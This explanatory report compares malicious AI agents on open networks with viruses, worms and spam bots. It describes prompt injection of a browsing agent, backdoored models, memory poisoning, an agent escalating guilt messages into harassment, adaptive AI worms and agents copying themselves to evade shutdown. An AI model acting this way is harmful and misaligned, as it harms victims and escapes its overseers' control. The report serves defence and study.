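# Malicious software agents on open networks: threats, lessons from computer viruses, and defences

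## What is a malicious software agent?

A malicious software agent is a program that acts on its own over a computer network and harms other people or their machines. The person running it may intend the harm, the harm may be a by-product of an ordinary goal such as keeping customers from cancelling, or an outsider may have taken control of someone else's program. Security specialists have fought harmful programs since the viruses and worms of the 1980s, but nearly all of these programs either followed fixed instructions or waited for a person's commands. Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now work out their own steps towards a goal, and both companies and members of the public run them on the internet.

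### Software agents and AI agents

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. For example, a program that watches online auctions for a second-hand camera and decides when and how much to bid is an agent. A program that copies files to a backup disk every night is not, because its programmer fixed every step. The border has never been sharp, and there was already enough argument about it in 1996 that *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposed a formal definition to separate agents from other programs.

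An AI agent is a software agent in which a large language model makes the choices and tools carry them out. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by repeating that prediction, and on its own it can only write. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns the writing into action by giving the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) writes this as agent = model + harness. As a commercial example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's programming agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

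Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a flight from Dublin to Rome on Friday for under €150. The harness sends the model her request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools: a flight search, her calendar and a payment form. The model outputs a line of text, in an agreed format, that names the flight search and the date. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and adds the list of fares to the model's input. The model's next output calls up the calendar, which shows a meeting on Friday morning, so the following output selects an evening flight. Depending on what the woman has allowed, the harness then either asks her to approve the payment or pays without asking. If the airline's site returns an error, the harness adds the error message to the input too, and the model tries something else.

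*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. If a programmer had set the order "search, calendar, payment" in advance, engineers would call the system a workflow. The example is close to real use. OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in for flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web.

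Reid and colleagues use verbs such as "choose" and "plan" to describe patterns of behaviour. An agent "plans" when it produces output that would count as planning if a person had produced it. These verbs do not imply that the agent understands or intends anything, and how dangerous it is does not depend on whether it does.

The model works only from the text in its input, where the woman's request sits alongside fares, error messages and whatever else the tools return. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that a model picks its words partly by chance, so the same input can lead to different actions on different days, and one well-behaved run does not guarantee another. They also note that the model keeps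 no memory between conversations, but some harnesses store notes and feed them back in later, so anyone who can alter the notes can influence the agent's later actions.

The travel agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission to act. The agent can spend the woman's money with the airline login and card details, and so can anyone who copies them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists credential theft among the main threats to agents because a thief can then do whatever the agent is permitted to do on every service that accepts those credentials.

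One common precaution is a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. An agent that only compares fares could run in a sandbox with access to a few travel sites but not to the woman's email. Such precautions also make an agent less useful. This one, for example, could not look up her frequent-flyer number in her email.

It also matters where the model runs. Usually it runs on servers operated by its developer or another provider, and the harness calls it over the internet, so the provider has a record of the calls and can close the account. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on suitable hardware without its developer's involvement. In that case, no provider can notice abuse or cut off access.

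### Open networks

An open network is one that strangers can join and act on without a central owner's approval. The internet is the main example. A bank's internal network is closed, since the bank decides which programs run there, can inspect them and can switch them off.

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by the rules the parties share. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent. In the middle, several organisations accept a common set of rules, as in a marketplace. At the open end, there is no central authority, and an organisation whose agent meets another may not know whom the other agent represents, what its goals are, or whether it is an AI at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it has been, because an adversary can easily manipulate a record of good behaviour.

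Agents built on language models are themselves poor at telling malicious agents from honest ones. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent humans play. Werewolf is very different from commerce, but the result fits a wider worry that training inclines these models to cooperate with whoever is talking to them.

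The lack of a common owner also means that nobody on an open network has the authority to issue every agent an identity or to order a shutdown that all operators must obey. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and sets its task. Shared safeguards exist only where participants volunteer to build them, and an operator with bad intentions can decline to take part.

Releasing an agent is also easy. A company usually has to satisfy its own risk and compliance staff first, whereas a private person can decide alone in an evening. One operator can run many copies of the same agent at once. The same conditions make agents useful. The travel agent can deal with an airline it has never used before because it needs nobody's permission to visit the site.

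### Viruses, worms and the first "malicious agents"

This report refers to several older kinds of harmful software, or malware. A virus is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs or files and runs when the infected program runs. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. A Trojan horse has a hidden harmful function, often looks like something the user wants, and does not copy itself. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one party controls remotely. A spam bot sends or posts unwanted messages in bulk.

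These categories overlap in practice. *Malicious Software* (Chen and Tally, 2008) describes worms used mainly to install other malware, and botnets of up to hundreds of thousands of machines that criminals rented out for spam and other purposes. A worm infection could therefore lead to a home computer sending spam.

Zeltser (2000), in *The Evolution of Malicious Agents*, defined a malicious agent as a program that "operates on behalf of a potential intruder" to help attack a system or network. The definition covered viruses, worms and Trojan horses, along with newer programs that let an intruder control a machine remotely. Zeltser's main concern was a worm that could both spread by itself and take remote commands.

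"Agent" in that sense meant a representative, much as an estate agent represents a seller. It implied little about who made the decisions. Zeltser noted that the spying viruses of the day were limited because their authors had to program their behaviour in advance, and the remotely controlled programs left the decisions to the person giving the orders. (Researchers on mobile agents, programs that moved between host computers in the 1990s, had a security literature of their own.)

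The meaning has since widened in two ways. The program may now choose its next step, so an intruder can give it a goal instead of a list of commands. There may also be no intruder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets out the newer concerns. It covers hostile data that a model encounters in training or in use, and models with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden way to make the model misbehave. It also covers models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue objectives at odds with what their operators want. Zeltser's definition excludes that last case because the program is not working for an attacker.

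### Hostile, self-interested and hijacked agents

An agent can cause harm because its operator wants it to, because of how it pursues a goal, or because of an outsider. A hostile agent is one built or instructed to do harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of people at once while appearing to each victim as a single attentive admirer. The agent exists to defraud these people, and they lose money if it works as designed.

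A self-interested agent pursues its own goal or its operator's, and harms others only when that serves the goal. Most such agents are usually harmless. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* quotes Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's description of a personal shopping agent that knows its owner's tastes and budget and takes account of rival bidders in an auction. It acts in its owner's interest, as a human buyer would.

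Problems arise when an agent's goal rewards bad conduct. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent told to reduce the number of customers who cancel a service. Messages that make customers feel guilty lower cancellations, so the agent sends more of them, in stronger terms, until they amount to harassment, which the operator never asked for. If the operator finds out and leaves the agent running because the figures look good, the case becomes more like the hostile kind, though no definition sets the exact point at which it becomes one.

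A hijacked agent has a legitimate operator, but an outsider has redirected it to other purposes. For example, an agent browsing the web for its owner might open a page and follow an instruction someone planted there to send the owner's private data to a stranger. This is prompt injection, and the operator may have done nothing more than let the agent read web pages. An outsider can also hijack an agent through a backdoor planted before the operator switches the agent on.

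Other authors divide these cases differently. Chocron and colleagues first ask whether the operator intended harm, so they class both the harassing agent and the hijacked browser as unintentional. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) distinguishes systems that people deliberately design for illicit ends from systems with a benign design whose harmful conduct emerges from interactions between agents. Both divisions are reasonable for assigning blame. For defence, it helps to treat hijacking separately, because the operator of a hijacked agent is usually also a victim and has good reason to help stop it.

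The three kinds can look identical from the outside. Suppose a small online shop suddenly receives millions of price queries an hour and its site slows to a crawl. A hostile agent might be trying to knock the shop offline. A self-interested agent might be checking prices constantly so that its owner can undercut them, with no concern for the shop's other visitors. A hijacked agent might be acting on text that a third party planted. The shop's records would look the same if somebody had misconfigured a price-monitoring agent, which Chocron and colleagues include among their examples. Such a fault belongs to none of the three kinds, because the harm serves nobody's goal.

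The evidence that would settle the matter is usually split between the shop and the company that hosts the model. The shop can see the requests and where they appear to come from. The hosting company can see the agent's instructions and the account behind them, but cannot easily find the relevant session. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent, but learned that it came from an OpenAI test only when the two companies connected their separate investigations.

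Even an operator with full access to an agent can misjudge the cause of its behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which tampering with a memory shared between agents looked like misalignment, a defect in the model's own goals. The agent's explanation may not help, because it can be fluent and still leave out the stored note or web page that triggered the action.

The right repair depends on what made the agent malicious. Retraining the model won't fix a poisoned memory, and cleaning the memory won't fix a goal that rewards harassment. A hostile operator won't make either repair, so outsiders have to block the agent, close its accounts or find the person behind it. Legal responsibility also depends on the cause. *A Criminology of Machines* argues that liability is relatively clear when people build a system for an illicit purpose, and much less clear when the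 unlawful conduct emerges from agents that nobody designed to break the law.

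## What did computer viruses and worms teach about spread and defence?

Viruses and worms have spread between computers for more than forty years, and researchers measured several outbreaks closely. These programs had nothing like an AI agent's ability to choose its next step, but they still spread faster than people could stop them, and some surprised the people who wrote them.

### The Xerox worms

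The first programs called "worms" did useful jobs. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network and many were idle at night. The worm ran in pieces, called segments, on several machines at once. The segments exchanged status messages, and when one stopped sending them, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another made wake-up calls by telephone, and a third tested the connections between up to 120 machines.

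None of these worms broke into machines; an idle machine had to accept a request to load the program. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for writing to disks so that colleagues had no reason to fear for their files.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. Restarting a machine didn't help, because the worm soon loaded itself again and crashed it. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines. Every computer that loaded the bad copy crashed before it could join the worm, so the worm stayed below its set size and kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, and nobody could tell which ones still held a running segment of the worm. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a special message that made every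 segment halt. It stopped the worm, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed.

They never fully explained what happened that night, but they found other ways a worm could grow past its limit. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as dead and starts a replacement on another machine. When the cable is reconnected, four machines are running a worm that should occupy two, even though every segment has followed its rules.

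Shoch and Hupp then wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew too large. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. But Xerox owned every machine, and Shoch and Hupp wanted to be able to stop their own program. Neither is true when a stranger releases a worm on an open network.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

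Fred Cohen, then a graduate student in California, wrote an experimental virus in November 1983 after eight hours of work. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a "possibly evolved" copy of itself. An infected program spreads the virus with the permissions of whoever runs it. If Anna shares a program with Ben, and Ben shares one with Carol, a virus can travel from Anna to Carol even if the two have never dealt with each other.

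With the administrators' consent, Cohen tried the virus five times on a shared computer. Each time it gave him full control of the system in under an hour, and once in under five minutes, even though some users whose programs it infected knew about the test. He had avoided exploiting any programming flaw, so the virus relied only on the sharing that the system allowed. After hearing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments.

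Cohen also asked whether a program could examine any other program and decide correctly whether it was a virus. He proved that none can:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, D always gives the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone can then write a program P that contains a copy of D and starts by running D on P itself.
3. P does the opposite of what the answer implies. On the answer "virus", P infects nothing. On the answer "not a virus", P infects another program.
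4. If D's answer is "virus", P infects nothing, so P is not a virus and D is wrong. If D's answer is "not a virus", P infects another program, so P is a virus and D is wrong again.
5. D is wrong about P either way, which contradicts the first step. No perfect detector can exist.

Watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, does not avoid the problem. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run. A compiler can produce a new version of itself, so it counts as a virus under his definition. Knowing when it will produce one requires judging its inputs correctly in advance. Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, says Cohen's formal definition never won wide acceptance partly because it also covers ordinary compilers and text editors.

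The proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but it still allows one that catches nearly all the viruses in circulation. A detector that labelled every program a virus would never miss one, but it would be useless. Practical products accept some false alarms and some misses. Cohen noted that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, and that a suitable virus can get past any particular detector. He expected the two to keep evolving against each other. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should aim for what works well in practice.

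Cohen found only one policy that was provably safe in general, which was to isolate users from one another. That would also end the sharing that made the computers useful.

### The Morris worm

Cohen's virus spread only when people ran infected programs. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread across the internet by itself. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he aimed to demonstrate the weakness of network security. Spafford, who analysed the worm at the time, is more cautious about the motive because Morris has never discussed it in public. The worm contained no code intended to destroy data or to stop its own spread.

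Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he tried to limit it to one copy per machine. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. A machine that answered "yes" 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies, each using processing time. Morris had also expected shutdowns, typically every week or two, to clear the copies, but machines were reinfected far too quickly for that to help. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine reached 100 within about an hour, compared with a normal level below 10.

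Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. Newspapers reported about 6,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced that number to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone had applied the same percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. Other sites had different mixes of machines, so the percentage may not have held there. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000. Estimates of the cost were even less certain. The Harvard researcher's ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

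The response was quick but disorganised. Within twelve hours of the worm's appearance, programmers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it, but many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could not receive the advice. Morris had asked a friend at Harvard for help, and the friend posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. GAO found that users did not know whom to tell about the worm, and that staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs. University experts still cleared the worm from most sites by the evening of 4 November. Within weeks, after another break-in, the US Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate future responses.

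A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage as well as to enter the computers. The Second Circuit held that the law required intent only for the unauthorised access, so Morris was guilty even if he had misjudged what his program would do. His accounts at several universities did not make his access authorised, because the worm had entered computers on which he had no account.

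### Code Red and Slammer

By 2001 the internet was much larger, and a single flaw could expose hundreds of thousands of machines. On 19 July that year the Code Red worm began spreading through a Microsoft program that many websites ran on. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, with a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. The paper cites an estimate that recovery from the worm and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion.

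Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. David Moore, Vern Paxson and other researchers found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for administrators to coordinate a response. It infected fewer machines than Code Red in total, at least 75,000. It had no instructions to damage files, but its traffic overloaded networks, which put some cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

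### A simple model of an epidemic

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, had adapted the mathematics of infectious disease to computer viruses in the early 1990s. Their simplest model treats every machine as alike and equally likely to pass the infection to any other. If i is the fraction of machines infected, then

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The left side is the rate at which the infected fraction changes. β (beta) is how many machines an infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean, and (1 − i) accounts for machines that already have the virus. γ (gamma) is the rate at which people clean infected machines. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again.

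If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 a day, and 1% of machines are infected at the start, new infections amount to 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.5% of all machines a day. Cleaning removes 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%, so the infection grows, at first doubling in a little over two days. Growth slows as clean machines become scarcer. When 60% of machines are infected, new infections (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) and cleaning (0.2 × 0.6) both come to 12% of all machines a day, so the infected share stays at 60%, even though each infection lasts only five days on average. In general, the infected share i settles at 1 − γ/β.

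If the cleaning rate γ rises to 0.6 a day and the infection rate β stays the same, cleaning outpaces infection from the start. The infected share falls from 1% to 0.5% in about a week, and to less than 0.05% in a month. The virus dies out as long as people keep γ above β, even if they don't catch every copy at once.

This threshold helps explain why most viruses of the time never became a serious problem. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White analysed virus incidents in a large population of personal computers and found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in them. Many of the others fell below the threshold. The viruses that did spread did so more slowly than the simple model predicts, which Kephart and White attributed to people swapping software mostly within small local groups.

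Their data already pointed to the model's main weakness. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* notes that the model assumes equal contact between all machines, despite overwhelming evidence that real networks are uneven. Cohen had seen this unevenness on a shared computer in 1984, where a few users accounted for most of the sharing, and he suggested that protecting them would greatly slow a virus. On a network with a few very well-connected machines, cleaning machines at random can achieve little, while protecting the well-connected ones can restore the threshold.

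Worms are harder to defend against because they raise β enormously, while γ still depends on how fast people work. The settings that Moore and colleagues used to simulate Code Red imply a β of about 72 a day. To hold such a worm below the threshold, people would have to find and clean infected machines within 20 minutes on average. Moore and colleagues left cleaning out of their model because they judged it too slow to matter during an outbreak. Without cleaning, the infection eventually reaches every vulnerable machine unless something blocks its path.

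### How fast must a quarantine be?

Moore and colleagues therefore tested quarantine, in which networks block the worm's traffic while specialists prepare a repair. They simulated two kinds of filter. A blacklist blocks all traffic from the addresses of known infected machines. A content filter blocks messages from any address if they contain a recognisable piece of the worm.

The researchers counted a filter as fully effective if it held the infection to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, which they considered the minimum time experts would need to develop and distribute a cure. They also required it to succeed in 95% of simulated outbreaks, because a few chance infections in the first minutes could put an outbreak far ahead of the average. With no defence, a worm like Code Red infected 55% of vulnerable machines in four hours on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs.

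Against a worm like Code Red, the blacklist worked if it reacted within 20 minutes, and the content filter worked if it reacted within two hours. The blacklist has less time because it must identify each newly infected machine separately. A content filter can stop every copy once someone has identified the worm, provided that all the copies share a recognisable piece. A blacklist can also cut off uninfected machines if the detection system makes a mistake.

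Faster worms left defenders very little time. To limit a worm ten times as fast as Code Red to 10% of machines, defenders had to react within three minutes using blacklists or 18 minutes using content filters. For a worm a hundred times as fast as Code Red, they had about two minutes even with content filters. At Slammer's initial rate, the number of infected machines would double fourteen times in two minutes, growing from one to about 16,000.

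These figures apply only if every network installs the filter and receives each warning at the same moment. Moore and colleagues next simulated filtering by only some networks, using a map of the internet from July 2001. The worm was again like Code Red, and the content filter reacted in two hours. When three-quarters of customer networks took part, the worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the large internet providers worked much better, because traffic between other networks passes through them. The ten best-connected providers could intercept nearly 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines, and with the top 40 taking part, the infection stayed below 5%.

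Even with the 100 best-connected providers filtering, a worm ten times faster still reached at least 18% of machines, however quickly the filters reacted. The filters covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm infected enough machines at the start to spread through the few routes left open. Moore and colleagues concluded that a quarantine would have to work automatically, within minutes, on nearly all of the internet's routes. They also report a proposal to limit how quickly any machine can contact new ones. If everyone adopted this limit, it could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten and give the filters longer to react, but the infection would still grow exponentially.

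All these results come from simulations of the internet as it was in 2001, so the exact times do not apply to today's networks. But it would still be hard to get competing companies in many countries to install the same filter before an outbreak.

### Slow repairs, uniform software and no recall

A patch installed before an outbreak fully protects a machine against the flaw it fixes. Microsoft had released the relevant patches about a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer, but many machines had not received them. After Code Red struck, most of the affected machines took sixteen days to get the patch, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later, long after the worm's first fourteen hours of growth. Patches installed during a fast outbreak therefore mainly prevent later infections.

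Carelessness was only part of the reason that known holes stayed open. More than a month after the Morris worm of 1988, several manufacturers had still not supplied repairs. One told GAO that it had to prepare about a dozen versions of each fix for its different computers and check every version in case the repair opened a new hole. Some sites also had no one who knew how to install a fix.

The variety of machines on the early internet gave some protection. About three-quarters of the computers connected in 1988 ran some form of the Unix operating system, but the Morris worm could run on only two makes of machine running particular versions of it. Spafford credits this variety with limiting the worm to at most 10% of the internet. A worm's author needs to find only one flaw if most machines share it, and by 2003 machines had become much more alike. Spafford reports that well over 95% of known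 viruses and worms by then targeted Microsoft products, which he blames on poor design and software quality as well as the company's market share.

But software variety also has drawbacks. In 1989 Spafford argued against promoting incompatible software as a defence, because common systems had let experts across the country exchange copies of the worm and work on it together.

Once a worm is released, its author can't control it any better than anyone else can, unless the program includes a way to stop it. Morris tried to undo the release within hours and failed, and network monitors were still recording his worm's attempts to spread in early December. Finding and removing the copies is also hard. In the early 1970s, a program called Reaper removed copies of Creeper, a harmless self-copying demonstration program, but Cohen warned that machines can be reinfected while others are still being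 cleaned.

A security researcher slowed the WannaCry worm by accidentally triggering its off switch. On 12 May 2017 the worm began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Europol estimated that it hit more than 200,000 machines in 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track infections, and only afterwards learned that the worm shut itself down whenever the address responded. New infections fell sharply, but files that were already encrypted stayed locked. Other versions without the switch soon appeared, though a patch released two months before the outbreak protected against all of them.

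## How do autonomous agents differ from viruses and spam bots?

A single patch protected computers against WannaCry, but an AI agent that fails to exploit one flaw can look for another. Agents also differ from older malware in their size, running costs and ability to hold a conversation. The table compares typical cases, but real programs can combine them; for example, an agent can spread like a worm.

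| | Virus | Worm | Spam bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next action | Its author, in advance | Its author, in advance | The botnet's controller, who sends out message templates and address lists | A language model, one step at a time, towards a goal that a person has usually set |
| How far behaviour changes after release | Very little, though some viruses alter their own code | Very little, unless it can receive new commands | Only when the controller sends new orders | A great deal, in response to errors, replies and new information |
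| What must be copied | A piece of code, into another program | A complete program, usually small | The bot program, which other malware or a trick installs | Instructions, memory and harness, plus the model if the agent can't reach one online |
| What resources it needs | People who run infected programs | Machines with a flaw it can exploit | Many internet connections and millions of addresses | A powerful processor, or access to a model running elsewhere |
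| How it earns its keep | Often it earns nothing | Ransoms or the rental of infected machines, if anything | A few sales from an enormous number of messages | Fraud, theft, or work that criminals would otherwise need people to do |
| How it can be recognised | A known piece of code in a file | A known piece of code, or a surge in traffic | Bulk sending from addresses that soon appear on blocklists | Heavy processor use, very large file transfers or frequent calls to a model |

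### Fixed and improvised attacks

A conventional worm can use only the attacks its author chose before releasing it, so patching every flaw they exploit stops the worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm with no fixed set of attacks. An open-weight model worked out an attack for each machine, and if that attack failed, the model could use the result to try something else. In a test on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to most of them.

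Suppose an office has an out-of-date web server, a camera that still uses its factory password, and a shared folder containing an administrator's login. Patching the server keeps out a worm that relies on the server's flaw. An agent might still get in through the camera or with the login, so the office has to fix all three problems.

An agent can also use information that did not exist when its operator released it. Guan and colleagues' worm had access to newly published security notices, and it exploited three flaws made public after its model was trained. An ordinary worm would have needed new code for each one. But the experimental worm relied on known flaws and common configuration mistakes, so ordinary fixes would still have blocked it on any machine that had them.

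Improvised attacks are harder to filter. A content filter needs a piece of code that every copy shares, but an agent may attack two machines in entirely different ways. Guan and colleagues' worm still left regular traces, such as the repeated use of stolen logins on different machines. But the researchers chose not to hide it, and they warn that a criminal's version might be much harder to spot.

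### The economics of spam

Spam can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores it, because each message costs so little to send. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a botnet called Storm to measure how many people respond to spam. A few master servers sent commands through relay machines to ordinary infected computers, which sent the spam. The researchers ran eight of the relays and changed the links in some messages so that people who clicked on them reached harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm would have sent these messages anyway, so the study did not add to anyone's spam.

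One of the copied sites was an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the site showed an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. Over 26 days, Storm's computers received instructions to send 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages.

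The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole botnet's pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day. However, a customer who hired a spammer at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages would have paid more than $25,000 to make those 28 sales. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since using their own botnet cost them little. They warned other researchers not to assume the same response rate for other campaigns.

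Many frauds need a conversation as well as a first message. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that a fraudster can send millions of emails for almost nothing but must spend time on everyone who replies. Let d be the fraction of these people who will eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of dealing with each person who never pays. Answering everyone is profitable if the gains exceed the losses:

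dG > (1 − d)C, or equivalently d > C/(G + C)

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 worth of time talking to each person who replies and takes $2,000 from each victim. The fraud is profitable only if more than 1% of those people end up paying. If a program cuts the cost of each conversation to 20 cents, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one person in 10,000.

Herley uses this model to explain why fraudsters tell absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes. The stories put off sceptical people before they waste the fraudster's time. If conversations take almost no time or money, a fraudster has less reason to put anyone off, and can tell a more believable story and pursue less promising victims.

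Romance-baiting scams show how much of a scammer's work a program might do. Scammers spend weeks or months befriending people by text message, then persuade them to put money into fake investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% handled the early conversations, largely from scripts.

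The researchers also asked 22 volunteers to exchange messages for a week with two partners, a person and a language model. The volunteers thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human. The sample was very small, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, so experienced fraudsters might have done better. Even so, the model kept up a friendly conversation for a week and got nearly half the volunteers to install an app.

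The gangs had only partly automated their work when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using AI every day, mainly to translate, polish or draft messages that a person then sent. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, so automation had not yet lowered C for these gangs. The gangs also left the final stage, taking the victim's money, to senior staff. Cheaper models would reduce the cost advantage of forced labour, but gangs might still not automate the final stage.

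### The weight of a model

Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its small test network, whereas Slammer spread across the internet within minutes. The AI worm was slow because it called its model hundreds of times for each target. This gives defenders more time, but faster processors and more efficient models will reduce that time.

Models are also large. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which an agent copied a model file of about 119 gigabytes to another machine. At 100 megabits per second, copying a file that size takes more than two and a half hours. Security experts told Live Science that moving such files across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

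Running a large agent is not necessarily expensive for the attacker. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its model on machines it had taken over, so in a real attack the victims would have paid for the processing. An agent can avoid carrying a large model file by using a commercial model over the internet, but then the provider can cut it off.

### Could an agent copy only its "personality"?

An agent such as OpenClaw that uses a model over the internet does not need to copy the model to multiply, which is the basis of an argument about "personality self-replicators". A few text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They hold its instructions, a description of its character and its notes from earlier sessions. Together they total about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Palisade's model file. Anyone can download the harness for free, so an agent could put its files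 on a rented server and start a second agent there with the same instructions and memories.

An owner might ask for a copy of an agent for ordinary reasons, such as having a spare. The danger comes from copies that nobody supervises. Agents can change their own files, so the copies would gradually diverge. Those with files that made them better at copying themselves and staying online would become more common, similar to how chain letters spread, even if no agent wanted to survive.

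The argument is convincing about copying, since current models can easily upload small files and start a program. Keeping the copies running is harder. Each one needs a server, access to a model and usually a way to pay for both. The hosting company, the model provider and the payment service can each cut it off, whereas a worm uses its victims' machines. Agents might earn their own money through work or fraud, but many attempts in early 2026 failed, and some of the success stories came from people selling guides to making money with agents.

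In the epidemic model, small files raise β, the rate at which each copy produces new ones. Dependence on outside companies could raise γ, the rate at which copies disappear, but only if those companies notice the problem. An agent on a rented server looks much like any other web application that calls a language model, so a copy that causes no obvious harm might run for a long time.

An agent that switched to an open-weight model would escape the provider's control but would again need powerful hardware. Not every copy would need its own, however. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, copies on weak machines sent their queries to infected machines that were running the model. In a similar outbreak, many copies could rely on a few powerful machines. Finding and shutting down one of those machines would disable the copies that depended on it, unless they could switch to another.

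Copying an agent's files also does not guarantee that the copy will have the same abilities. If the copy has to use a weaker model, it may follow the same instructions badly or fail at tasks the original could do. So although the personality argument shows that agents can be easy to copy, a lasting outbreak would also need reliable access to capable models.

### Do agents only speed up familiar crime?

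Some security specialists think agents mostly help criminals do what they already do. Jeff Watkins, a consultant, told Live Science that the realistic near-term worry was criminals using agents to "accelerate familiar attack chains". Another expert, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the self-copying agent in Palisade's experiment "more a worm with a planner attached".

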